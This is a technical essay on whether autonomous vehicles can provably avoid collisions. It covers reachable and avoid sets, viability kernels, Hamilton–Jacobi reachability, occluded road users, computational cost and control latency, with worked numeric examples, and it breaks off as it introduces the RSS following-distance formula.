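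Even at ordinary driving speeds and with fairly gentle manoeuvres, there may be no action that rules out a collision. Suppose a car can accelerate or brake at 4 m/s². After $t$ seconds it may be up to $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4t^2 = 2t^2$ metres ahead of or behind where it would have been at constant speed. The positions it could occupy at that moment make up its forward reachable set. Now suppose two such cars are driving in one lane at 20 m/s, 100 metres apart, with the ego vehicle somewhere between them.

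| Time from now | How far each car may be from its predicted place, either way | Road between the two cars that is certain to be free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2 m | 96 m |
| 3 s | 18 m | 64 m |
| 5 s | 50 m | 0 m |

If the two cars start 100 metres apart, an ego vehicle 4.5 metres long no longer fits between them after about 4.9 seconds. Starting them 30 metres apart reduces that time to about 2.5 seconds.

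Fraichard (2015) notes in *Motion Safety with People* that the region a person could reach keeps expanding until it covers the whole environment. A planner that has to stay out of that region then finds no solution. Leung and colleagues raise the same objection for road traffic, and consider this kind of planning practical only over short horizons.

However, the growth of these sets shows only that no plan fixed in advance is safe. A policy might still be safe, since it lets the ego vehicle react to where the other cars go. The boxed-in car is stronger evidence that a collision can be unavoidable. If the front car brakes while the rear car accelerates, every fixed plan and every policy leads to a collision, even if the ego vehicle knows in advance what both drivers will do.

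*Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reached a similar result by computation. It finds a set of states in which the autonomous vehicle is safe when a single car ahead behaves in the worst possible way. With a second hostile car behind, the set is empty, so the model has no state in which the vehicle is ever guaranteed to avoid a collision.

### Collisions that will happen and collisions that others could cause

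Drivers who are boxed in by other vehicles are in the avoid set but not in an inevitable collision state, and almost all of them get home without a collision.

Once reachable sets cover everything, the robot cannot prove that it will stay clear of people, but a collision is not necessarily inevitable. Fraichard's 2015 paper blurs this difference when it concludes that "every state for the robot becomes an ICS" (inevitable collision state). That is true only if the robot treats every place where a person might be as occupied. A person can't be in all those places at once, so most of those collisions will never happen.

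Bekris describes a much weaker category, the "region of potential collision", which contains every state from which at least one of the vehicle's own plans leads to a collision. A car on an empty road with a tree beside it is in that region, because it could steer into the tree. The terms "potential", "possible" and "inevitable" do not describe degrees of the same danger.

When a vehicle is in an inevitable collision state, engineers can only try to make the impact less severe. In the avoid set, the vehicle can often still avoid a collision, for example by leaving a larger gap as soon as other road users allow it, so it would be a mistake to plan only for an impact.

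### Road users out of sight

So far we have assumed that the ego vehicle knows where everyone is, but real sensors have a limited range and cannot see through parked vans. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) states that, in general, a robot with a limited field of view cannot be guaranteed to avoid every collision in unknown surroundings where things move.

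A van is parked with its edge one metre from the ego vehicle's path. A jogger who comes out from behind it at 4 m/s enters the path 0.25 seconds later. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 5 m/s (18 km/h) and is two metres from the crossing point when the jogger appears, it gets there after 0.4 seconds. With a response time of half a second, it has not yet begun to slow down. Every car that passes the van at this speed and distance is two metres from that point at some moment, so a collision-free pass is not guaranteed for any of them. A guarantee would require passing more slowly or further from the van.

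Nistér and colleagues handle this by assuming that there are hidden road users at blind corners and behind parked cars, wherever it would be reasonable to expect them. They also assume a maximum speed for these road users.

Sensor range alone limits how fast an autonomous vehicle can safely drive. Suppose the ego vehicle can see 50 metres of road, has a response time of half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². It can stop within that distance from speeds up to about 24.6 m/s, so it can avoid hitting a stationary obstacle such as a fallen tree. On a single-track road, an oncoming car may come into view at 50 metres. If both vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally well, each has 25 metres to stop, and the maximum safe speed drops to about 16.4 m/s. If the oncoming driver does not brake, no speed limit rules out a collision, because the oncoming car can hit the ego vehicle even when it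 is stationary.

### How well the premises hold

The weakest of the four premises is that others may do anything they physically can, because most of the time they are trying not to crash. In a 2007 paper, Fraichard looked at robots that had already worked among the public, including museum guides in Toulouse, Bonn and Washington and an automated wheelchair that its developers tested in the concourse of Ulm's central station. All of their collision-avoidance methods violated at least one of the three criteria. The guides' methods treated moving people as stationary, and the wheelchair's ignored collisions beyond a time limit. Yet none of these robots had noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectured that this was "because and only because people took care of the collision avoidance", and that among blind people there could have been collisions. Nobody tested this, but it is hard to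 think of a better explanation.

*Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) argues that all but the most conservative manoeuvres are safe only if the surrounding road users act responsibly.

Even "worst-case" calculations usually assume some of this cooperation. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) calculates the gap that an autonomous vehicle needs to merge onto a motorway. In its worst case, the car ahead brakes to a stop while the car behind accelerates, but the calculation assumes that the driver behind reacts after 2.5 seconds. This reaction time comes from American road-design specifications and is based on the 95th percentile. At 25 m/s, the driver covers more than 60 metres before reacting, so the gap has to be long, and no gap would be long enough if the driver never reacted.

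Assuming the worst can also make vehicles hesitate, though the evidence on this is mixed. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) compared several assumptions that each of two small vehicles could make about the other. When both assumed the worst, their progress score fell by 0.054, and on anticlockwise runs they stalled 0.42 times per run instead of 0.08. Assuming the best didn't improve any measure. On recordings of human drivers, the worst-case rule came closest to the distance that people keep from each other (1.26 metres, against 1.44 for the humans). Hesitation became a problem only when both vehicles were hesitant, so these figures don't carry over directly to a car among human drivers who expect it to move.

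The ego vehicle's abilities are limited, and whether it can rule out a collision depends on how they compare with those of other vehicles. Leung and colleagues found that with two cars, the avoid set eventually stops growing as the time horizon lengthens if the human's car is no faster and has no greater control capabilities than the ego vehicle. A pursuer who starts far enough away then never catches up. They call this a strong assumption because real cars have different engines, and note that without it the set may grow without limit. Equal abilities also don't help the boxed-in car, because the car in front keeps it from outrunning the car behind.

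Driving more slowly shrinks the region of inevitable collision, but it doesn't stop other vehicles from driving into the ego vehicle. Nistér and colleagues consider a weaker requirement, that the ego vehicle be stationary when a collision happens. If other vehicles could close in from all sides, even this requirement would make it impossible to drive at speed on a congested motorway.

The argument fails over a short horizon if there is enough room. In the table above, 64 metres of road are still certain to be free after three seconds, so a three-second guarantee is easy to give. But in dense traffic, with 30 metres between the other two cars, a horizon of 2.5 seconds is long enough for the argument to hold. A planner that looks five seconds ahead, as is typical on a motorway, will encounter the problem every day.

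The premise that the car has no exit holds only in some places and at some moments. It fails if there is an empty lane or a hard shoulder, or if the driver behind keeps a long distance. For every exit to be closed, the front car also has to brake just as the rear car speeds up and the cars alongside hold their positions, either by coincidence or because the drivers coordinate. An engineer may leave such combinations out of $D$, but this gives a weaker guarantee. Leung and colleagues think that absolute safety may be impossible in many common scenarios with walls or several other parties, and that it "may not be realistic" on a crowded road.

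### Where safety without a time limit is provable

The argument depends on its premises, so a permanent guarantee should be possible in some situations where a premise fails. Researchers have found several such situations, all more orderly than a road.

One approach comes from viability theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within given limits. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which the system can stay within its limits forever. If the only limit is "no collision", the kernel consists of every state that is not an inevitable collision state.

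The standard algorithm finds it by elimination. Start with $K_0$, a grid of all the states that are not collisions. Then go through them repeatedly, and each time remove the states from which no action leads to a state that is still there:

$$K_{n+1} = \{\, s \in K_n : \; \exists u, \; g(s,u) \in K_n \,\}$$

Here $g(s,u)$ is the state one step later. When a round removes nothing, what is left is the kernel for that grid.

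A toy car driving toward a wall shows how this works. It moves a whole number of squares per step, up to three, and can change its speed by one before each move. The first round removes the states in which the car will crash on its next move even if it slows down. These are speed 3 with zero or one free square ahead, and speed 2 with none. At speed 3 with two free squares, the car can avoid crashing on its next move by slowing to 2, but this leaves it at speed 2 with no free squares. The first round removed that state, so the second round removes speed 3 with two free squares. The third round removes nothing. The car therefore needs at least 0, 1 and 3 free squares at speeds 1, 2 and 3, or $v(v-1)/2$, which is the familiar quadratic growth of stopping distance with speed.

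The original algorithm can accept unsafe steps when applied to a real vehicle, because it allows a step to end close to a surviving state rather than exactly on one, and it doesn't check for obstacles between one step and the next. *Viability-Based Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation* (Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari, 2019) corrected both faults by using a grid that contains only states the vehicle can reach exactly and checking the whole path between them. In simulations of a simple robot in seven scenarios, some with moving obstacles and some with additional limits on speed or visibility, the robot never violated its constraints.

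When obstacles move, the program has to include time in the state, and its clock has to end somewhere. Every trajectory eventually runs past that end, so the algorithm removes every state and returns an empty set. In general, Bouguerra and colleagues can therefore only find states that are safe until a chosen time $T$. They describe two exceptions. In a "freezing" world, all the obstacles stop or leave for good by time $T$, so the clock can stop there. In a "periodic" world, the obstacles repeat the same movements, as revolving doors and lifts do, so the clock can go back to zero. The robot is then safe for ever, but only because it knows the obstacles' movements in advance. Neither exception covers road traffic, because traffic never stops for good and other drivers' movements aren't known in advance.

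In the *asteroid avoidance problem*, a robot has to get past obstacles that drift without rotating. *Motion Planning in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Reif and Sharir, 1994) gives efficient algorithms for the two-dimensional version with a constant number of obstacles on known trajectories. For a simple version of the problem, *Guaranteeing Safety in Spatially Situated Agents* (Kohout, Hendler and Musliner, 1996) gives necessary and sufficient conditions to guarantee that a safe path exists. These conditions relate the number, size and speed of the obstacles to the robot's top speed.

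Adding obstacles or slowing the robot can leave it with no action that guarantees it will avoid a collision. Suppose ten obstacles, each two metres wide, advance side by side at 5 m/s towards a small robot in front of the middle of the row. The robot has to move ten metres sideways to get round them. At 10 m/s this takes one second, during which the row advances five metres. With a hundred obstacles it takes ten seconds, so the row must start at least 50 metres away for the robot to escape.

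The 1999 technical report *Guaranteeing Safety in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* extended these results to obstacles whose positions and paths the robot learns only as it goes. Its planning algorithm also allowed for its own worst-case computing time. In more than ten machine-weeks of testing, a simulated robot called Dodger met well over a million obstacles without being hit.

In *Guaranteed Avoidance of Unpredictable, Dynamically Constrained Obstacles using Velocity Obstacle Sets*, a master's thesis at MIT, Wu (2011) allowed obstacles to turn unpredictably, though at a fixed forward speed and with a maximum rate of turn. The area that such an obstacle could reach grows without limit, but Wu obtained a guarantee for all time by considering velocities instead of positions. After $t$ seconds, an obstacle with speed $v$ is at most $vt$ metres from where it began. Over a long time, a robot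 that holds a constant velocity can meet the obstacle only if its own speed is about $v$ or less. The set of dangerous velocities therefore stays bounded even as the set of dangerous positions grows, and the robot is safe as long as it picks a velocity outside the first set.

The guarantee depends on the starting positions of the robot and the obstacles. Wu warns that a robot among unpredictable vehicles may be struck if it stops and surrounded if it keeps moving. In simulations, limiting the horizon removed the guarantee, though the robot's routes were generally more direct. The method is also better suited to open space, where a fast enough robot can hold its course indefinitely. A car between two crash barriers has far fewer velocities to choose from, and with traffic ahead and behind, it may have none that is safe for ever.

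## Committing to a plan and reacting as events unfold

Wu's robot picks a safe velocity and holds it, whatever the obstacles do. In traffic there may be no velocity that is safe to hold this way, but a driver rarely needs one, because they can look again a moment later and do something different. A guarantee can account for this if it covers policies, which choose actions in response to new observations, as well as committed plans.

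### The order of the choices

Over three steps, a vehicle has a committed plan that guarantees safety if

$$\exists u_0\, \exists u_1\, \exists u_2 \;\; \forall d_0\, \forall d_1\, \forall d_2 : \; \text{no collision}$$

It has a policy that guarantees safety if

$$\exists u_0\, \forall d_0 \;\; \exists u_1\, \forall d_1 \;\; \exists u_2\, \forall d_2 : \; \text{no collision}$$

In the first line, the same three actions have to work against everything the others might do. In the second, $u_1$ comes after $d_0$, so the vehicle may choose a different $u_1$ for each $d_0$ it observes.

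A car is 24 metres from an obstacle that is about to move left or right. The car needs 20 metres to swerve, so it can drive straight on for another 0.2 seconds before it has to pick a side. If the obstacle starts to move within 0.1 seconds and the car takes at most 0.1 seconds to respond, the car will swerve in time towards the side that the obstacle has left free. Driving straight on at first is therefore guaranteed to be safe under these conditions, whereas braking would certainly lead to a collision and swerving immediately might or might not.

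This works only because $D$ contains a deadline for the obstacle to decide. If the obstacle may hesitate for longer, it can still be undecided when the car reaches 20 metres, and the car then has to guess. The car could also brake at that point, but it would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s, compared with 4 m/s if it had braked at 24 metres.

The standard example in the mathematics of pursuit is the "lady in the lake", which *Perspectives on characteristics based curse-of-dimensionality-free numerical approaches for solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (2017) cites as a game with a solution in policies but none in committed plans. In one version, a woman in the middle of a round lake, 100 metres in radius, swims at 1 m/s. A man who can't swim runs along the shore at 4 m/s, and she wants to land where he isn't. He can reach any point on the shore within 79 seconds and she needs at least 100,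 so he could be waiting wherever she decides in advance to land. But if she watches him, she can first swim in circles 24 metres from the centre. One lap takes her 151 seconds and takes him 157, so she eventually reaches a point directly across the centre from him. From there she can swim to the nearest point on the shore in 76 seconds, and he needs 78.5 to run there.

### Working backwards from the horizon

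There are far too many policies to try one by one. If the vehicle and the other road user each have three actions, there are 27 committed plans over three steps but $3^{13}$ policies, or about 1.6 million, because a policy must specify an action for every history.

It is much easier to start at the end. Let $S_0$ be the states that are not collisions. A state is safe for $T$ steps if some action leads, whatever the others do, to a state that is safe for $T-1$ steps:

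$$S_T = \{\, x \notin C : \; \exists u \;\; \forall d \in D, \;\; f(x,u,d) \in S_{T-1} \,\}$$

Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, gave a recursion of this kind for keeping any system within permitted limits. Each round first shrinks the permitted set to leave a margin for the worst disturbance, then finds the states from which some action reaches the smaller set. The controller can calculate all the sets in advance and store them. If the current state is in the stored set for that time, the controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. If it isn't, disturbances can push the system outside its limits whatever the controller does.

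An example in LaValle's *Backprojections* (2020) shows why the recursion has to work with whole sets of states. A robot moves two places left or right on a number line, and nature then adds −1, 0 or 1. From −2, a move to the right is certain to end in the set {−1, 0, 1}, but not on any particular one of the three. A program that searched separately for states certain to lead to −1, to 0 and to 1 would find none.

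If $D$ contains only one behaviour, the recursion becomes the elimination procedure that finds the viability kernel. UW CTRL's course text *HJ reachability* points out that with no other road users, the avoid set is the set of inevitable collision states.

In an example with another road user, a small delivery vehicle and a child are on a ring-shaped path of eight squares around a kiosk. In each step, the vehicle stays where it is or moves one square in either direction, and then the child moves. The gap is the number of squares clockwise from the vehicle to the child, and it starts between 1 and 7. They have collided if the gap at the end of a step is 0 or less, or 8 or more. The table shows the gaps from which the vehicle can guarantee safety.

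| Steps | Child moves up to one square | Child moves up to two squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 7 |
| 1 | 1 to 7 | 2 to 6 |
| 2 | 1 to 7 | 3 to 5 |
| 3 | 1 to 7 | none |

After the vehicle moves, the faster child can change the gap by up to two in either direction, so to be safe for one step the vehicle's move must leave a gap of 3, 4 or 5. It can do this from any gap from 2 to 6. To be safe for two steps, the vehicle has to end the first step with a gap from 2 to 6, so its move must leave a gap of exactly 4, which it can do from 3, 4 or 5. To be safe for three steps, it would have to end the first step with a gap of 3, 4 or 5, but the child can always choose among five gaps, so no starting position is safe for three steps.

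With the slower child, the first round removes nothing, so no later round can remove anything. Starting from any gap, the vehicle can stay safe forever. Its policy is to step away when the child comes near and stay put when the child is opposite.

### The equation in continuous time

Cars don't move in squares or take turns. To get from the recursion to a continuous version, first replace the question "safe or not?" with a number. Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance that separates the vehicles, or a similar margin, with $\ell(x) \le 0$ if they have collided. The smallest margin that the ego vehicle can guarantee over $T$ steps is

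$$V_T(x) = \min\bigl\{\ell(x), \; \max_u \min_d V_{T-1}(f(x,u,d))\bigr\}, \qquad V_0(x) = \ell(x)$$

On the ring, with a gap of 4 and the faster child, this margin is 4, 2, 1 and 0 squares for horizons of 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps, respectively. With the slower child, it drops to 3 and stays there.

Then make the steps shorter and shorter. Let $f$ now give the state's rate of change, and let $t$ count up to zero, so that $t = -5$ means that five seconds of the horizon remain. The recursion turns into the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation*:

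$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\Bigl\{0, \; \max_u \min_d \, \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d)\Bigr\} = 0, \qquad V(x,0) = \ell(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ gives the change in the margin for a small change in each state variable, so $\nabla V \cdot f$ is the rate at which the margin rises or falls. The ego vehicle chooses $u$ to make this rate as high as possible and the others choose $d$ to make it as low as possible. The solution $V$ is the *value function*, and the avoid set for a horizon of $|t|$ seconds is

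$$\mathcal{A}(t) = \{\, x : V(x,t) \le 0 \,\}$$

The minimum with zero ensures that a longer horizon can't increase the margin. Without it, the equation would describe only the states in which the others can cause a collision at the exact end of the horizon. Bansal and colleagues distinguish these from the states in which the others can cause a collision at any time before then. For example, two cars that collide after three seconds may be well apart again after five.

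One simple case has an explicit solution. A small vehicle can move in any direction at up to 5 m/s and change direction instantly. Coming within one metre of a person counts as a collision, so $\ell$ is the distance between them in metres, minus one. A runner at 6 m/s gains one metre per second on the fleeing vehicle, so $V$ is $\ell$ minus the length of the horizon in seconds. Over ten seconds, the avoid set is a circle of radius 11 metres around the runner. A person moving at 3 m/s never gains on the vehicle, so the avoid set is the one-metre circle for every horizon.

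The value function also gives the vehicle its instructions. The strongest response is the $u$ that attains the maximum in the equation, which here means driving straight away from the person at 5 m/s. Leung and colleagues use a larger set, the *safety-preserving controls*:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{safe}}(x) = \{\, u : \; \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d) \ge 0 \,\}$$

These are all the actions that keep the margin from falling, whatever the others do. Against the person at 3 m/s, the vehicle has to move away at 3 m/s or more. That leaves it free to move sideways at up to 4 m/s at the same time, since $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$, so it can keep going roughly where it wanted to go. (A controller on a real car can use this freedom to stay close to its planner's route.)

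A real car can't change direction instantly, so its avoid set has a less regular shape. In the sets that Leung and colleagues computed for two cars, one slice is pear-shaped because a car can swerve its front more quickly than its rear. If the ego vehicle is the faster car, the avoid set extends behind the other car, which might brake abruptly. If the other car is faster, the set extends in front of it, where the ego vehicle might not get out of the way in time.

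*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) points out that published theorems have sometimes omitted two conditions needed for $V \le 0$ to mark exactly the avoid set. First, the set of collision states must include its boundary. Second, for each state and each action of the ego vehicle, the velocities that the others can bring about must form a convex set, one without gaps or dents.

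Their counterexample has a point that drifts steadily towards a single-point obstacle. The ego player can push it sideways with any strength from −1 to 1, but the opponent can push only with −1 or +1. On the line that leads straight to the obstacle, the equation gives a value of zero, so the older theorem puts this line in the avoid set. But the ego player can always avoid the obstacle. It waits without pushing until the opponent's push, which is never zero, moves the point off the line. It then pushes in the same direction at full strength, and the opponent can't bring the point back. Hirsch and colleagues say this should not immediately worry practitioners. On a road, the equivalent opponent would be a driver who could only brake fully or accelerate fully.

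### Where others could be, and where they could force a collision

Many planners instead look for a trajectory that stays out of the other road users' forward reachable sets. If they find one, the vehicle can follow it safely without any further sensing.

A committed plan has to avoid much more space than the vehicle needs to avoid. In ten seconds a person moving at 3 m/s could be anywhere within 30 metres of their starting point. The avoid set has a radius of one metre, so the plan must keep the vehicle more than 31 metres from that point ten seconds from now. On open ground the vehicle can still get past the person by a wide detour. From five metres away, it could move outwards at 3 m/s and sideways at 4 m/s, and it would reach the far side after about 16 seconds, more than 50 metres from where the person started. On the ring, the slower child could be on any of the eight squares after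 four steps, so no committed plan is safe for that long, though there is a policy that is safe for ever.

Leung and colleagues attribute the excess caution to this open-loop view, in which the ego vehicle's later observations have no effect on its later actions. Engineers usually compensate by planning over a short horizon and recalculating often. This helps, but it makes safety depend on how well and how often the planner runs. A program can calculate the avoid set before the journey and store it as a table, so the vehicle only has to look up the current state.

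One advantage of forward reachable sets is that their guarantee doesn't rely on any reaction. The equation above assumes that the ego vehicle sees the current state and responds at once. If the sensors lose sight of the other car for a second, a state just outside the avoid set may no longer be safe, whereas a trajectory that avoids the forward reachable set is as safe as before. Forward sets also take less computation. In Leung and colleagues' model, the other driver's car has four state variables, while the pair of cars needs seven.

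The avoid set can also be overcautious, because it is computed as if the other driver wants to crash. Leung and colleagues found that when two cars are side by side at similar speeds, the set is so wide that the ego vehicle may react to a car that is just staying in its lane.

### Who sees whose move first

On the ring, the child moved second in each step, after seeing what the vehicle did. In the continuous theory, the other road users have the same advantage. They follow a *non-anticipative strategy* $\gamma$, a rule for responding to the ego vehicle's actions. If two sequences of ego actions are the same up to some moment, $\gamma$ must give the same responses up to that moment, so the others can respond to what the ego vehicle is doing now but not to what it will do later.

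Bansal and colleagues explain that this needn't mean the others are actually watching the vehicle. Wind, for example, doesn't respond to what the vehicle does, but a guarantee has to cover every possible gust, including the worst one for whatever the vehicle is doing.

With strategies of this kind, Hirsch and colleagues define the safe states and the avoid set as follows:

$$\text{safe: } \; \forall \gamma \;\; \exists u(\cdot) : \text{no collision} \qquad\qquad \text{avoid set: } \; \exists \gamma \;\; \forall u(\cdot) : \text{collision}$$

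Each statement is the negation of the other, so every state is in one set or the other, depending on whether the ego vehicle can avoid a collision or the others can force one.

There is a catch in the definition of "safe", because the ego vehicle chooses its actions after $\gamma$ is fixed, as if it knew the rule by which the others will answer. No real vehicle knows that. What makes the result usable is *Isaacs' condition*, which requires that the order of the two choices makes no difference at any instant:

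$$\max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d) = \min_d \max_u \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d)$$

Zhang and Fisac note in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) that, under this condition, the game is equivalent to one in which both sides observe the current state and act on it. The ego vehicle then needs only an ordinary policy.

The condition usually holds for separate cars because each driver's controls affect only their own car. This makes $\nabla V \cdot f$ the sum of a part that depends on $u$ and a part that depends on $d$, so the ego vehicle can maximise its part without knowing $d$. *A time-optimal feedback control for a particular case of the game* (2020) relies on the same separation in a game where one car chases another.

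Mathematicians call the either-or result the alternative, after a theorem in Subbotin and Krasovskii's *An alternative for the game problem of convergence* (1970). In *Guidance–Evasion Differential Game*, Chentsov proves a version for games in which the players must also stay within given bounds. Both theorems hold only under conditions about which sets include their boundaries.

If both sides choose at the same time in steps of a fixed length, there may be states in which neither can guarantee the outcome. Bertsekas and Rhodes divide the states of a pursuit game into those where the evader can guarantee escape, those where the pursuer can guarantee capture, and those where neither side has a guarantee.

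The ring with the faster child has such a state, at a gap of 4 with a horizon of three steps. If the child moves second, the table shows that it can force a collision. If the child moves first and the vehicle sees the move before choosing its own, the vehicle can get through all three steps. If they choose at the same moment, the vehicle's best options are to step one way or the other, and the child's are to run two squares either way. The child can force a collision within the next two steps if it approaches from the side the vehicle is stepping towards. Otherwise, the vehicle is safe for the rest of the horizon. Neither can do better than choose a direction by coin toss, so the vehicle survives half the time.

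Shorter time steps reduce the advantage of moving second, because a car at 20 m/s travels only 20 centimetres in a hundredth of a second. In continuous time, the advantage disappears for separate cars. Shorter steps don't help a vehicle with a long response time, because the others can do a lot before it responds.

**Hidden information.** The either-or result also assumes that the ego vehicle can observe the state. At a blind junction, it may be unable to detect whether a cyclist is coming from the left or the right. There may be a safe action for each case but no single action that is safe in both. For inexact measurements, Bertsekas and Rhodes found sufficient conditions for safety, but not conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, so a vehicle that fails their test may still be safe.

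Zhang and Fisac split the problem into the time before the ego vehicle detects a hidden road user and the time after. Before detection, the ego vehicle follows a committed trajectory, and the hidden road user is assumed to see everything and do the worst thing possible. Once the ego vehicle's sensors detect the road user, both react to each other and the ordinary avoid set applies. The hidden road user can force a collision only if it gets into the avoid set before it is detected. For each point of a proposed trajectory, the planner therefore works out where a road user could still be hidden when the ego vehicle reaches that point, and rejects the trajectory if any of those places is in the avoid set.

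Zhang and Fisac give the example of overtaking a slow lorry on a road with oncoming traffic. A planner that avoids the whole forward reachable set of every car that might be hidden by the lorry may never pull out. A person would slow down, edge towards the other lane for a better view, and go back if something came. Zhang and Fisac's method permits this as long as the ego vehicle can still go back from every point along the way. The method handles only one hidden road user this way, and the ego vehicle has to stay out of the whole forward reachable set of any others.

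### What the computation costs

To solve the equation numerically, a program lays a grid over the states and computes $V$ at every grid point. With ten values for each variable, two variables need a hundred points and seven need ten million, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Leung and colleagues used 13 values for each of the two position variables and 9 for each of the other five, giving a grid of almost ten million points. The calculation took about 70 hours on an eight-core desktop processor. A smaller problem with five variables, for one car and a wall, had about 138,000 points and took 40 minutes. Even the larger grid was coarse. Its points were 2.5 metres apart along the 30 metres of road it covered, and the program had to interpolate between them, so the resulting table only approximates the equation's exact guarantee.

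A third car would add four more variables for its position, heading and speed. With 9 values for each, the grid would have 6,561 times as many points. If the time per point stayed the same, the 70 hours would become about 52 years.

Several methods reduce the computation needed. Bansal and colleagues describe methods that split certain systems into smaller parts and still get the exact answer, which made it possible to handle a drone model with ten variables. Other methods treat some variables as disturbances, which makes the avoid set larger than necessary but keeps the guarantee. *Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) also uses a conservative approximation to provide a guarantee in high dimensions. Neural networks can approximate the value function with less memory, but Bansal and colleagues report that conservative guarantees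 are possible only in some cases.

For several cars, the usual solution is to compute one table for the ego vehicle and one other car, then look up each neighbour separately. Wang, Leung and Pavone (2020) do this in *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions*, and warn that the vehicle may then face a conflict over which neighbour to avoid first.

Sometimes choosing which neighbour takes priority can't resolve the conflict. Suppose the vehicle that can move at 5 m/s has a person on each side, both 1.1 metres away and able to move at 3 m/s. The vehicle could stay at least a metre from either person alone indefinitely. But if both people step inwards at once, at least one will be within a metre of the vehicle a tenth of a second later, wherever it goes. No action keeps both margins from falling, because the vehicle would have to move away from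 each person at 3 m/s and they are on opposite sides. Two tables that each show a safe state therefore don't guarantee that the vehicle can stay safe from both people. Wang and colleagues' controller accounts for all the threatening neighbours together and gives them equal weight, which resolves the conflict when a common solution exists.

Groups of drones can avoid the difficulty by coordinating. Bansal and colleagues describe one scheme in which each drone has a fixed priority and treats those above it as moving obstacles. In another, central logic combines the pairwise results to guarantee safety for three vehicles at once. Both depend on all the vehicles following the same scheme, which other drivers on a road have not agreed to do.

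## What a faster control loop gains and what it cannot

The avoid set assumes the ego vehicle senses the current state and responds to it instantly. Real vehicles take time to respond, and the length of the delay can change an action's class.

### How response time changes an action's class

Take the car at 20 m/s again, which needs 25 metres to brake for the obstacle and 20 to swerve round it. In the five metres between, it has to wait and see which side is free. Suppose the obstacle starts to move immediately. A car with a response time of $r$ seconds travels $20r$ metres before the swerve begins, so waiting at a distance of $d$ metres guarantees safety only if

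$$r \le \frac{d-20}{20}$$

At 24 metres the limit is 0.2 seconds.

A planner that updates three times a second may have to wait 0.33 seconds for its next update. The car travels 6.7 metres in that time, more than the whole five-metre window. If it drives straight on from 24 metres until the next update, it ends up 17.3 metres from the obstacle, where no manoeuvre can prevent a collision. A controller that updates 50 times a second waits at most 0.02 seconds, during which the car travels 0.4 metres. If there are no other delays, the car can drive straight on from 24 metres until that update and still be guaranteed to avoid a collision.

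### Where the time goes

There are always other delays. In the worst case, the response time is

$$r = t_{\text{sense}} + t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{compute}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

The four terms are the time to capture and deliver the sensor data, the wait for the next update, the calculation time, and the lag of the steering or brakes. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls the total the end-to-end latency and includes in it the time to move data between programs.

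Suppose sensing and actuation each take 0.1 seconds and the calculation takes almost no time. The 50 Hz controller then has a response time of 0.22 seconds and needs 24.4 metres, so waiting at 24 metres is no longer safe. Doubling its rate to 100 Hz reduces the distance needed by 20 centimetres, while halving the sensing delay reduces it by a metre.

*A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) describes a small test vehicle with a 100 Hz control task. The median delay from camera image to motor command was 59.5 milliseconds. The neural network took 2.5 milliseconds of that, and most of the rest was spent reading out the camera and sending images over Wi-Fi. Some delays reached 308 milliseconds. A guarantee has to allow for the longest possible delay, and at 20 m/s a car travels more than six metres in 308 milliseconds.

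Full-size vehicles can be slower still. In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) measured an average of 522 milliseconds from perception to decision on a vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware. Passing messages between programs took 369 milliseconds of that. He and Shi let the programs share memory and overwrite old sensor data with new, which cut the average to 290 milliseconds. They calculate that this shortens an emergency stop from 64 km/h by 4.14 metres. A delay of 290 milliseconds would still be too long for the obstacle example, where the car has only 250 milliseconds even at 25 metres. The vehicle's laser scanner also delivers ten scans a second, so a 50 Hz controller would use each scan about five times.

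Computers can still react faster than people. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports a reaction time of 277 milliseconds for a driverless race car and cites 600 to 700 milliseconds as typical for human drivers.

Two groups have added artificial delays to learned driving systems to measure their effect. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, at least 91 per cent of routes were completed and collision rates were 0 to 25 per cent. Performance began to drop at about 150 milliseconds, and at 200 milliseconds collision rates were 83 to 100 per cent. We would expect a sharp threshold from the obstacle example, where 0.19 seconds is fast enough at 24 metres and 0.21 seconds is not. But delay can also make a controller overcorrect and weave, which may explain some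 of the collisions.

The other system, *SWIFT* (2026), combines a slow model of the surroundings with a fast path to the controls. In a simulator, its driving score was 75.6 at a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.2 at 500 and 11.3 at 1,000. It degraded more gradually than the first system, so 150 milliseconds is not a general limit. The delay also set the interval between decisions, so the effects of late and infrequent decisions can't be separated in this test.

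Nobody yet has a way to bound all of these delays together. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reviews methods for controlling the timing of individual layers and finds that no combination of them lets engineers fully guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### The safe following distance

For a car following another, there is a formula for what response time costs. It comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye. It belongs to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS, a set of rules that also covers who is responsible for a collision. The smallest safe gap is

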